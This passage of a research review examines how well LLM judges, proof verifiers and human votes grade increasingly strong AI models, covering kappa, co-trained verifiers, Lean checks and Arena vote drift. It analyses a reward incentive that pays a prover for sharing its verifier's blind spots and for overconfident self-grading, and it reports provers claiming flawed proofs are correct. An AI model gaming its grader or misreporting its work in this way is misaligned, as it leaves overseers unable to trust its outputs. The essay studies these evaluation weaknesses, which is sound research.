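Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general-purpose judges from nine providers on three collections of paired answers, gathering about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench contains experts' preferences between chatbot replies, RewardBench pairs a good answer with a bad one, and *JudgeBench* (2024) pairs right and wrong answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

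On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with the experts was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement and recommend that researchers treat kappa as the main figure.

Chance agreement can't account for the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa. A raw agreement of 84.9% corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 if two outcomes are equally likely, and 0.77 if three are. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, and a judge that rarely declares a tie will get most of those wrong. On JudgeBench, whose labels have no ties, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.61, close to the value of about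 0.62 expected from its accuracy of 81.2%.

The advice to report kappa is still good, particularly for strong generators. In the worked example above, the judge's raw agreement rose from 86% to 90.5% as the generator improved, but its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.46. When a generator is right 90% of the time, two graders who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be consistent but badly biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts when they repeated the test, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

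### Judges improve too

Because judges are language models, they can improve along with the generators. A developer can replace GPT-4o as the judge with a newer model, but the new scores will not be directly comparable with the old ones.

The results on *JudgeBench* strongly support the reply. In 2024 many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing on it. Norman and colleagues measured kappas of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 (the best rater of translation systems in 2025), 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. They had switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4, so some of these figures may be too low. On MT-Bench, the same three OpenAI models had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46, so that benchmark would not have shown the progress within OpenAI's family.

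Much of this improvement probably reflects better problem-solving. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) had people label whether chatbots' answers were correct, and found that a judge's performance depended considerably on whether it could answer the question itself. *Variation in Verification* shows one reason. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the answer they were grading, so a judge that got the problem wrong would reject a correct answer. On the hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

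In an extreme case, this method is worse than tossing a coin. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer, so its true positive rate is zero. When the generator is also wrong, the judge rejects the answer only if the two picked different wrong options, which happens about half the time, so its true negative rate is about 0.5. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin. Some judges did fall below 0.5 on the hardest reasoning questions.

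The researchers sorted the problems by difficulty, measured as the average share of correct attempts across all 15 models, and found that the value of a stronger judge depended on how hard the problem was.

- On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, a judge's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them.
- On easy problems, ability helped only up to a point. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly all of the very easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies as judges differed by about 0.1. Solving a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.
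- On hard problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, a stronger judge brought little or no benefit. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7.

This doesn't refute the reply, because "hard" here means hard for models from 2024 and early 2025, and a better judge will find many of these problems easy. But the result on easy problems suggests that a better judge will still have some weaknesses. The generator's strength also mattered. GPT-4o was a more useful judge than Qwen2.5 7B for weak generators, but its advantage shrank as the generators got stronger, because both judges missed more of the errors.

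Judges also improve unevenly across kinds of error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tested judges on 245 difficult pairs of answers in which one answer had a planted flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall, at 89.7%, but when the flaw was a missing qualification it was right only 59.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used only pairs that at least one of the judges got wrong, so the exact figures are unreliable. However, on a separate set chosen without reference to the judges' errors, the two judges most sensitive to omissions were among the three least accurate overall. If stronger generators make fewer false statements and more omissions, a judge's overall accuracy will be a poor guide to how well it grades them.

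Long pieces of work are even harder to judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on research agents, which search for evidence and write reports. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, detected 54.5% of the agents' tool-use failures and 47.5% of the failures in their reports. Newer judges may well do better, but the agents they grade have improved too.

### New judges tested on old answers

Most of the evidence that judges are improving comes from new judges grading the answers of older or weaker models. For example, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) used *PADMÉ*, a method for generating test data for judges of AI agents, to make 1,000 pairs of customer-service conversations. The same model produced both conversations in a pair, but under different hidden instructions, such as to be cold or to be warm. The conversation with the better instructions counted as the better one only if two small models agreed.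 In a sample, these labels matched the majority of three human annotators 85% of the time.

The 25 judges scored each conversation separately. Claude Opus 5 did best, putting 85.1% of the pairs in the right order. The labels matched the annotators about as often, so a higher score would have been hard to interpret. The agents were much weaker than this judge: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and nemotron-lightning-3.5, none of which uses more than 5.1 billion parameters at a time.

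Even on these agents, newer judges were not reliably better. The rank correlation between a judge's release date and its accuracy was 0.36, which was not statistically significant with 25 judges. Accuracy depended much more on how finely a judge scored, because Chang and colleagues counted ties as errors. The judges were also worse at telling acceptable conversations from good ones (63% right on average) than at telling bad ones from acceptable ones (73%). This is a concern for grading strong agents, which will seldom behave badly in obvious ways.

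Chang and colleagues' choice of agents is fairly common. The table compares the judges in five studies from 2026 with the sources of the answers they graded.

| Study | Some of the newest judges | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Three small open models |
| *JudgeProfile* | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several collections, including JudgeBench |
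| Norman and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | JudgeBench (GPT-4o), MT-Bench, RewardBench |
| *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mostly GPT-4o |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus | 32 open models, including DeepSeek-R1 |

*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) also tests its judging method on JudgeBench, with answers from GPT-4-class and Claude-3-class models. None of the six studies uses its newest judges mainly to grade models of their own generation, but six studies are too few to establish how common this is across the field.

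There are good reasons for the practice. A fixed collection lets researchers compare judges released years apart, and its labels are already paid for. Testing error detection also requires many errors, and the strongest models make few on questions with known answers.

Such tests probably overstate how good the judges are. A high score on *JudgeBench* shows that a judge can spot GPT-4o's mistakes, but the heatmaps in *Variation in Verification* suggest that a stronger model's mistakes would be harder to spot. A judge may also be especially likely to miss the mistakes of models of its own generation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer substantially more often if both were accurate overall, or if they came from the same developer. A judge that would have made the same mistake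 as the generator is unlikely to catch it by solving the problem itself.

Success on JudgeBench doesn't carry over to every kind of judging either. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better than Gemma 4 31B at telling right answers from wrong ones on JudgeBench (93.5% of pairs against 88.3%), but worse at predicting human preferences on Arena-Expert (59.0% agreement against 66.4%). Some of the disagreement on Arena-Expert must come from noise or differences in taste rather than errors by the judges.

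One result in *PADMÉ* goes against the idea that stronger generators are harder to grade. The judges were right on 74.9% of the pairs from gpt-oss-120b, compared with 70.5% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The hidden instructions may explain this, since a more capable model can more convincingly follow an instruction to be unhelpful, which makes the contrast easier to see. The judge doesn't have this clearer contrast when an agent tries to do well and fails.

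## Proof graders retrained alongside the prover

If judges miss more errors as generators improve, developers could keep retraining the judge alongside the generator. Mathematical proof is a natural place to try this because an answer key is not enough to grade it. A solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and many problems ask only for a proof, so they have no final answer to check.

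*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which a model that writes proofs (the prover) and a model that grades them (the verifier) improve in turns. Experts supplied the training grades at first, but the last two rounds used no human labels.

### Training the verifier and the prover

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a random sample of the proofs: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier reads a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score. If its score is s′ and the expert's is s, its reward in training is

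1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets this reward in full even if the flaws it lists do not exist. Experts therefore graded the verifier's critiques too, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. On a validation set, the average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the gain could be over-optimisation.

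The prover writes a proof followed by a critique and score of its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × c

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and c is the grade for its self-critique. Suppose c is 1. A prover that writes a worthless proof and admits it earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. Shao and colleagues added this term because the prover tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

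The incentive reverses when the verifier misses a flaw and gives a bad proof a score of 1. The prover can then earn a reward of 1 by also scoring the proof 1, but only 0.76 by scoring it 0. On these proofs, training rewards the prover for missing the same flaws as the verifier.

The two models are also closely related. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and started the prover from a copy of it. From the second round, they started the verifier from a model that combined proving and verifying. The finished system is a single model that does both.

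### Where human labels leave the loop

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. At first the researchers had the verifier write several critiques of each proof for experts to review. They then automated the review as well:

1. The verifier critiques the proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw, also several times. The critique stands if most of these checks confirm it.
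3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no critique stands, it gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure.

Repetition works well for flaws that the verifier detects only some of the time. If it detects a flaw in 30% of attempts, it will miss it 16 times in a row only 0.3% of the time. But if one flawed proof in ten has a flaw the verifier never detects, the procedure will label those proofs correct no matter how many attempts it makes, and the next verifier will train on those labels.

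Varying the grader's instructions may help it find some of these flaws. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that made a small model, GPT-OSS-120B, look for errors in different ways. One prompt told it to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. The model found 108 of 140 errors with the strictest prompt and nearly all of them with twelve prompts combined. However, the researchers had tuned the prompts on those same proofs, and the model wrongly rejected up to 37% of correct proofs when using them. Still, it could evidently find many errors that it missed under a general prompt.

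### What experts confirmed

Some of DeepSeekMath-V2's results are scores from its own verifier, including a comparison on 91 problems in which it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are weak evidence because the prover was trained to score well with an earlier version of the same verifier. Experts graded the contest results in the table.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
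|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. It kept a pool of proofs for each problem, critiqued each proof 64 times and rewrote the best ones. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks. The proofs of all 20 fully solved problems had passed every check. On the other problems, the system had usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

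So two rounds without human labels had not obviously made the verifier worse. But 20 correct proofs are too few to rule out that one in ten unanimously accepted proofs is wrong. Contest problems also resemble the ones experts labelled at the start, so the result is weaker evidence about research mathematics.

### How accurate are other proof graders?

Most proof graders are general models that are not retrained alongside a prover. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of IMO-level tests. Its grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and marking guidelines. The grader's average grades for 14 public models correlated with experts' grades at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. If the internal systems were closer to one another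 in quality, that restricted range could explain the lower correlation.

Single proofs were much harder to grade. Without a reference solution or guidelines, the best model, o3, chose the correct grade out of four only 54.0% of the time. A similar grader for short final answers agreed with people on 791 of 800 answers.

Results from 2026 that report each prover separately are mixed. *MathNet* (2026) had four models and human experts grade solutions to 35 olympiad problems. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each model and the experts accepted.

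| Prover | Llama 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Average of the four | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.2 | 41.6 | 31.4 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 96.2 | 74.3 | 85.5 | 73.0 | 82.2 | 84.8 |

The graders' average was within three points of the experts' for both provers. Individual graders were off by up to 25 points on the weaker prover and 12 on the stronger one. The smaller gap doesn't show that they were better at detecting the stronger prover's errors, since most of its proofs were correct. The figures are also imprecise because they come from only 35 problems.

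*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) tested seven judges on proofs that five provers wrote for 272 university-level problems. Experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones, so in every 1,000 proofs it wrongly passed about 128 and wrongly failed about 83. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

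These error rates combine all five provers. For the strongest, Gemini 3.0 Pro, the experts' average score was 0.91 out of 1 and the judges' was 0.957, so the judges deducted less than half as many marks. This fits the earlier evidence that judges miss many of a strong model's errors, though an average can't show which errors they missed.

A judge may also favour some provers over others. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that smaller verifiers were either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards proofs from some models, so the researchers stopped using them to judge correctness. On research-level lemmas in *LemmaBench* (2026), people confirmed only 67% to 83% of the proofs that LLM judges had accepted.

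### Mistakes shared by verifier and prover

The best argument for co-training is that the verifier keeps seeing the kind of proof it has to grade. Retraining on new answers recovered much of the accuracy that Singh and colleagues' judges had lost, and DeepSeek's procedure retrains the verifier without waiting for new human labels. A better prover may also make a better verifier, since models tend to judge answers more accurately when they can solve the problem themselves.

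The danger is that both models accept the same false step. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a similar arrangement for research in economic theory, acknowledges that a flawed lemma shared by the proposer and the verifier would pass undetected. Naik and colleagues found that even a single verifier sometimes repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and accepted it, and at other times supplied a missing argument itself without reporting the gap.

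Evidence on how often related models share mistakes is mixed. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded Gemini's proofs with similar accuracy (0.92 and 0.91). On o3's proofs, Gemini scored 0.89 and o3 scored 0.81, which suggests that o3 had trouble with its own mistakes, while Gemini did not. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges showed almost no tendency to overrate proofs from their own model family. Neither study tested a pair as closely related as DeepSeek's, in which each model starts from a copy of the other or a blend of the two.

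False statements offer an easy outside check. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to try to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to recognise whether the model claims to have one. On the August 2026 version, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. A developer could test a co-trained prover and verifier in the same way, since both are wrong whenever the verifier accepts a "proof" of a false statement.

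### Checking proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer checks. Its creator, de Moura (2026), stresses in *Lean* that it relies on a small trusted core, called the kernel, and that other programs can check the proofs independently. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so a more capable prover can't get a false step accepted by making it sound convincing. The kernel can have bugs, and developers fixed one in 2026, but more persuasive proofs don't make bugs harder to avoid.

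However, Lean checks only that the code proves the formal statement, so someone must confirm that the statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and a, b and c can all be zero. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. The more serious risk is a true statement that differs from the intended one and is easier to prove.

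OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows that a paper can come with Lean code without its main theorem having been checked. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. By mid-November, nobody had systematically checked many of the other statements, though Xena gives no reason to expect failures.

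Checking a theorem's statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and one post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

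Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the proof Lean checks may differ from the argument in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match its written proof. An AI system translating a proof into Lean can replace a flawed step with a correct one. This does not weaken the formal proof, but it means Lean's acceptance can't be used to grade the written one.

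Dekoninck and colleagues now use Lean to evaluate proofs because they think LLM judges may be biased and human grading is too slow. A person experienced in Lean compares each formal statement with its source, and a tool called Comparator prevents models from changing the statement's meaning. On the 53 questions from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%, although Sol did better on all the other current tests. The researchers suggest that Opus may be better at coding. A model's failure to produce a Lean proof is therefore weak evidence that it can't do the mathematics.

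Developers of a co-trained verifier could still use Lean as an outside check by formalising a sample of the proofs the verifier accepts. The sample would need to include proofs that are hard to formalise, since the verifier's undetected mistakes may be concentrated among them.

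## Human votes and answer keys as a moving standard

In each case so far, evaluators were measured against people's votes, experts' grades or an answer key. If that standard changes, the measurement is wrong. An evaluator can agree with people less because they have become stricter, or more because their judgments have drifted towards its mistakes.

The GenEval studies contained a hint of this. GenEval looked too strict towards Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the first study but slightly lenient in the re-audit, where people passed far fewer of that generator's pictures. The two studies used different questions and prompts, which may fully explain the change. In a cleaner test, people would judge the same systems repeatedly over a long period without knowing which systems they were judging.

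### Votes on unchanged chatbots

Chatbot Arena comes close to such a test by accident. Voters compare two anonymous answers and can choose one, declare a tie or vote "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only afterwards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied the public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of models that should not have changed, meaning dated versions that a company promises not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, and models with fixed, published weights. They dropped names such as gemini-pro, which can refer to a different model from one month to the next. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

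The votes record two kinds of judgment. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment, because the voter compares the answers with some idea of what is acceptable. Picking a winner is a relative one. In the researchers' simple model, a voter who sees answers of quality q_A and q_B, and who has an acceptance threshold r, votes "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer. Suppose the answers are worth 5 and 3. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks the first, while a voter with a threshold of 6 rejects both. The second voter also thinks the first answer is better, but the vote doesn't record it.

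The table shows how votes on the same pair changed, in percentage points per month.

| | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

A rise of 1.71 points a month is large compared with the average share of "both are bad" votes, which was 17.1%. The rise also appears without a statistical model. In all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, and their overall share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

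Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model consistently won about two-thirds of the decisive votes. Given the uncertainty, its share could have changed by up to 1.9 points either way over that period, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In the first months of 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, the stronger model's share fell, at one point to 9.4 points below its starting level. The stability is therefore well established only from about the end of 2023.

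### Stricter voters, harder prompts or a changed website

Comparing each pair only with itself removes differences between models, but it leaves other explanations. People may have asked harder questions, and companies may have run the same models with different settings. Arena's operators also changed the voting page 56 times.

Chen and colleagues tested each of these. They controlled for each prompt's language, whether it contained code or mathematics, and an LLM's labels for seven kinds of difficulty. This lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points. On easy English prompts with no follow-up, the rise was 1.30 points. A new limit or set of instructions would often change the length of a model's answers, so to check the settings, they looked at models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The rise there was 1.16 points. Within the periods between changes to the page,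 it was 1.03 points. The rise was positive in all 28 variations of the analysis.

The rise also appeared among individual voters, tracked by the scrambled network addresses in the log. Among addresses seen over at least a month, it was 1.90 points a month. For votes from the same address on the same pair, cast more than a month apart, it was 2.30, though this comparison uses only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were stricter too, with their first recorded vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. Changes in who voted therefore can't fully explain the rise. People may have raised their standards by using better chatbots elsewhere, but the log doesn't record what else they used.

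If the log were the only evidence, I would worry most about the alternative explanation that prompts became harder, because the log contains no text. People who have learned what chatbots can do may ask for more within the same difficulty category, and this would affect regular voters and newcomers alike.

The researchers estimate that unrecorded differences between prompts could account for the whole trend only if recorded and unrecorded features together explained about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the recorded features do alone. Stricter voting is the better explanation, but only a comparison on identical prompts could settle the question.

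Across the whole site, users voted more strictly over time, so the share of "both are bad" votes did not fall even though chatbots improved a great deal. That share was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, while an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023.

### Removing the drift with other pairs

If voters become stricter towards all models alike, votes on some unchanged models can be used to correct the votes on others. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of one model's comparisons in January and 22% in June, while the rate for pairs of other unchanged models rises by six points. Then only one point of the first model's seven-point rise is specific to that model.

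Chen and colleagues did this for 18 models, estimating each model's correction from pairs that did not include that model. Before the correction, "both are bad" rose significantly for 17 of the 18, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all of them. The correction reduced the average to 0.19 points a month, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

The method doesn't require knowing why the votes changed, since the effect of harder prompts would also cancel out if it were equal for all pairs. Its success is therefore not evidence that the voters caused the drift. The method also works only if people keep voting on old models, which a site has little other reason to show them.

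### One research idea rated twice

A smaller study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), found a change in the opposite direction. It had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, a researcher scored six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers did not know that an idea would be repeated.

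The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise was not statistically significant, and the study's title is firmer than this result. There is better evidence that individual ratings are noisy. The reliability of the two ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect repetition. With a typical measurement error of 1.585 points, one person's rating of an idea would have to change by

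1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

before the change was clearly more than noise. Such noise also limits how well any evaluator can do. If it is random, an evaluator that knew each researcher's settled opinion exactly would still have a correlation of only about √0.59, or 0.77, with a single round of ratings.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an evaluator to the first round's ratings. An LLM scored each idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and a regression turned those scores into a predicted overall rating. The evaluator then picked six ideas for each researcher from a pool of 100. These scored 0.29 points higher than the AI ideas in the first round, but the rating of the repeated idea had risen by more. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the 0.29-point gain became a 0.16-point loss.

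They concluded that fitting the evaluator had brought no lasting gain. That fairly describes the average, but its interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. One repeated idea per person is too noisy a measure to rule out a modest improvement. On average, nearly three of the six ideas were the same in both rounds, which left less room for a difference. Among the ideas that differed, a raw gain of 0.57 shrank to 0.12, which was also not significant.

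Arena's voters became stricter, while the Duke researchers became more generous, if they changed at all. Differences between the settings might explain this. Chatbots improved greatly over Arena's 15 months, whereas the Duke researchers had a few weeks, in which they became familiar with the rating form and saw many AI ideas that they rated well below the human-written one. The study was not designed to test these explanations. A developer can't update old ratings by assuming that people always become stricter.

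### Answer keys corrected by strong models

An answer key doesn't change, but it may have been wrong from the start, and this matters more as models improve. The poor reference translations in the 2025 translation contest were one example. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides another, from physics. It contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists, along with their answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. It initially seemed to fail several more, but when the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct each time.

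Chandra and colleagues don't say how many problems this affected, though each one would have lowered the score by two points. Disagreements prompted the rechecks, so if Astra and a specialist made the same mistake, it would probably have gone unnoticed.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted such errors on a larger scale. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and the benchmarks' own graders rejected 250 of its answers. Physicists then decided whether the fault lay with the question or its answer key, the grader, or the model.

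| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

By this count, the model was at fault in only 5% of the cases. Many of the grader errors were simple. For example, PHYBench's rule-based grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, an equal expression.

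The 5% figure is less certain than it looks. Two reviewers examined 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 22 of those 56 cases, the first two disagreed about whether the model was at fault, which is more than the 12 model errors in the final count. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

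The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high as well. On these four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues looked for flawed questions only among those that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, and then removed them. Its score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but it might have failed some of the removed questions even if they had been sound. For two other benchmarks, experts avoided this problem by reviewing every question in the sample, regardless of the model's answer. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 in CritPt.

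FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems written and vetted by mathematicians, has similar flaws. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original collection.

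Fresh expert grading can replace a doubtful answer key, but it takes a lot of work. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written proofs, with at least two referees for each. The referees often found routine steps worked out in detail but the hardest step glossed over, sometimes with a citation to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A hurried referee could easily miss such a gap.

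### When a perfect evaluator seems to get worse

Errors in an answer key can make even a perfect evaluator look worse as generators improve. Suppose 10% of a key's answers are wrong, and generators never give those wrong answers. If θ is the share of a generator's answers that are correct, grading by the key wrongly rejects 0.1 × θ of the generator's answers. The table compares grading by the key with grading by a perfect evaluator.

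| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really correct | 50% | 95% |
| Answers the key marks correct | 45% | 85.5% |
| Agreement between evaluator and key | 95% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Answers rejected by the key that the evaluator also rejects | 91% | 34% |

A researcher who trusted the key would report that the evaluator's true negative rate had fallen from 91% to 34%, when it was actually 100% both times. Wrong keys may explain part of the similar decline that *Variation in Verification* found in LLM judges.

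Drifting votes can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer had trained an evaluator in 2023 to predict how often Arena's voters would reject both answers. If its prediction for the fourteen long-running pairs was right that year, the same prediction would have been 7.8 points too low in 2024, though neither the evaluator nor the chatbots had changed.

When an evaluator agrees less often with human votes or an answer key than it used to, it may have got worse at grading new outputs, the standard may have moved or been wrong, or both. Asking today's raters to judge some old outputs helps to separate these causes. If they reject answers that earlier raters accepted, at least part of the problem lies in the standard. Whether to retrain the evaluator on new ratings depends on its purpose. Retraining would help it predict what users want today, but its scores would no longer be comparable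 with last year's.

### Relative judgments last longer

A change in strictness should do less damage to comparisons. Zhang and colleagues modelled a researcher's overall rating of an idea as

rating = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈

where x₁ to x₈ are the idea's scores on the eight criteria, the weights w show how much each criterion matters, and b reflects the rater's general leniency. In the difference between two ideas' ratings, b cancels out. If only b changes, every rating moves but the order of the ideas stays the same. The researchers found no significant change in the weights between their two rounds, which suggests that comparisons would have held up, at least over a few weeks.

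A change in the weight people give to different qualities does not cancel out. If people start to care more about brevity, they will prefer different answers, and an evaluator trained on their old choices will be out of date. This may have happened to Meta's reward models, which learned from choices between pairs of replies and still went out of date within about a month.

Correcting answer keys also tends to change scores more than rankings. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models all scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath but ranked similarly. In the physics audit, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the same order on four of the six benchmarks after correction.

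PHYBench was a serious exception. Before the correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%. Afterwards they were nearly level, at 89.9% and 90.2%. Most of the errors came from a grader that rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently wrote more of its answers that way, so the errors did not cancel out when the two models were compared.

Even on Arena, the size of a model's lead is less stable than the ranking. Chen and colleagues counted each tie or "both are bad" vote as half a win for both models when calculating ratings. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 70% of votes are decisive, it scores 61.7%. If stricter voters reduce that share to 56%, it scores 59.3%. The stronger model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks even though neither model has changed.

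## Testing an evaluator for generators that do not exist yet

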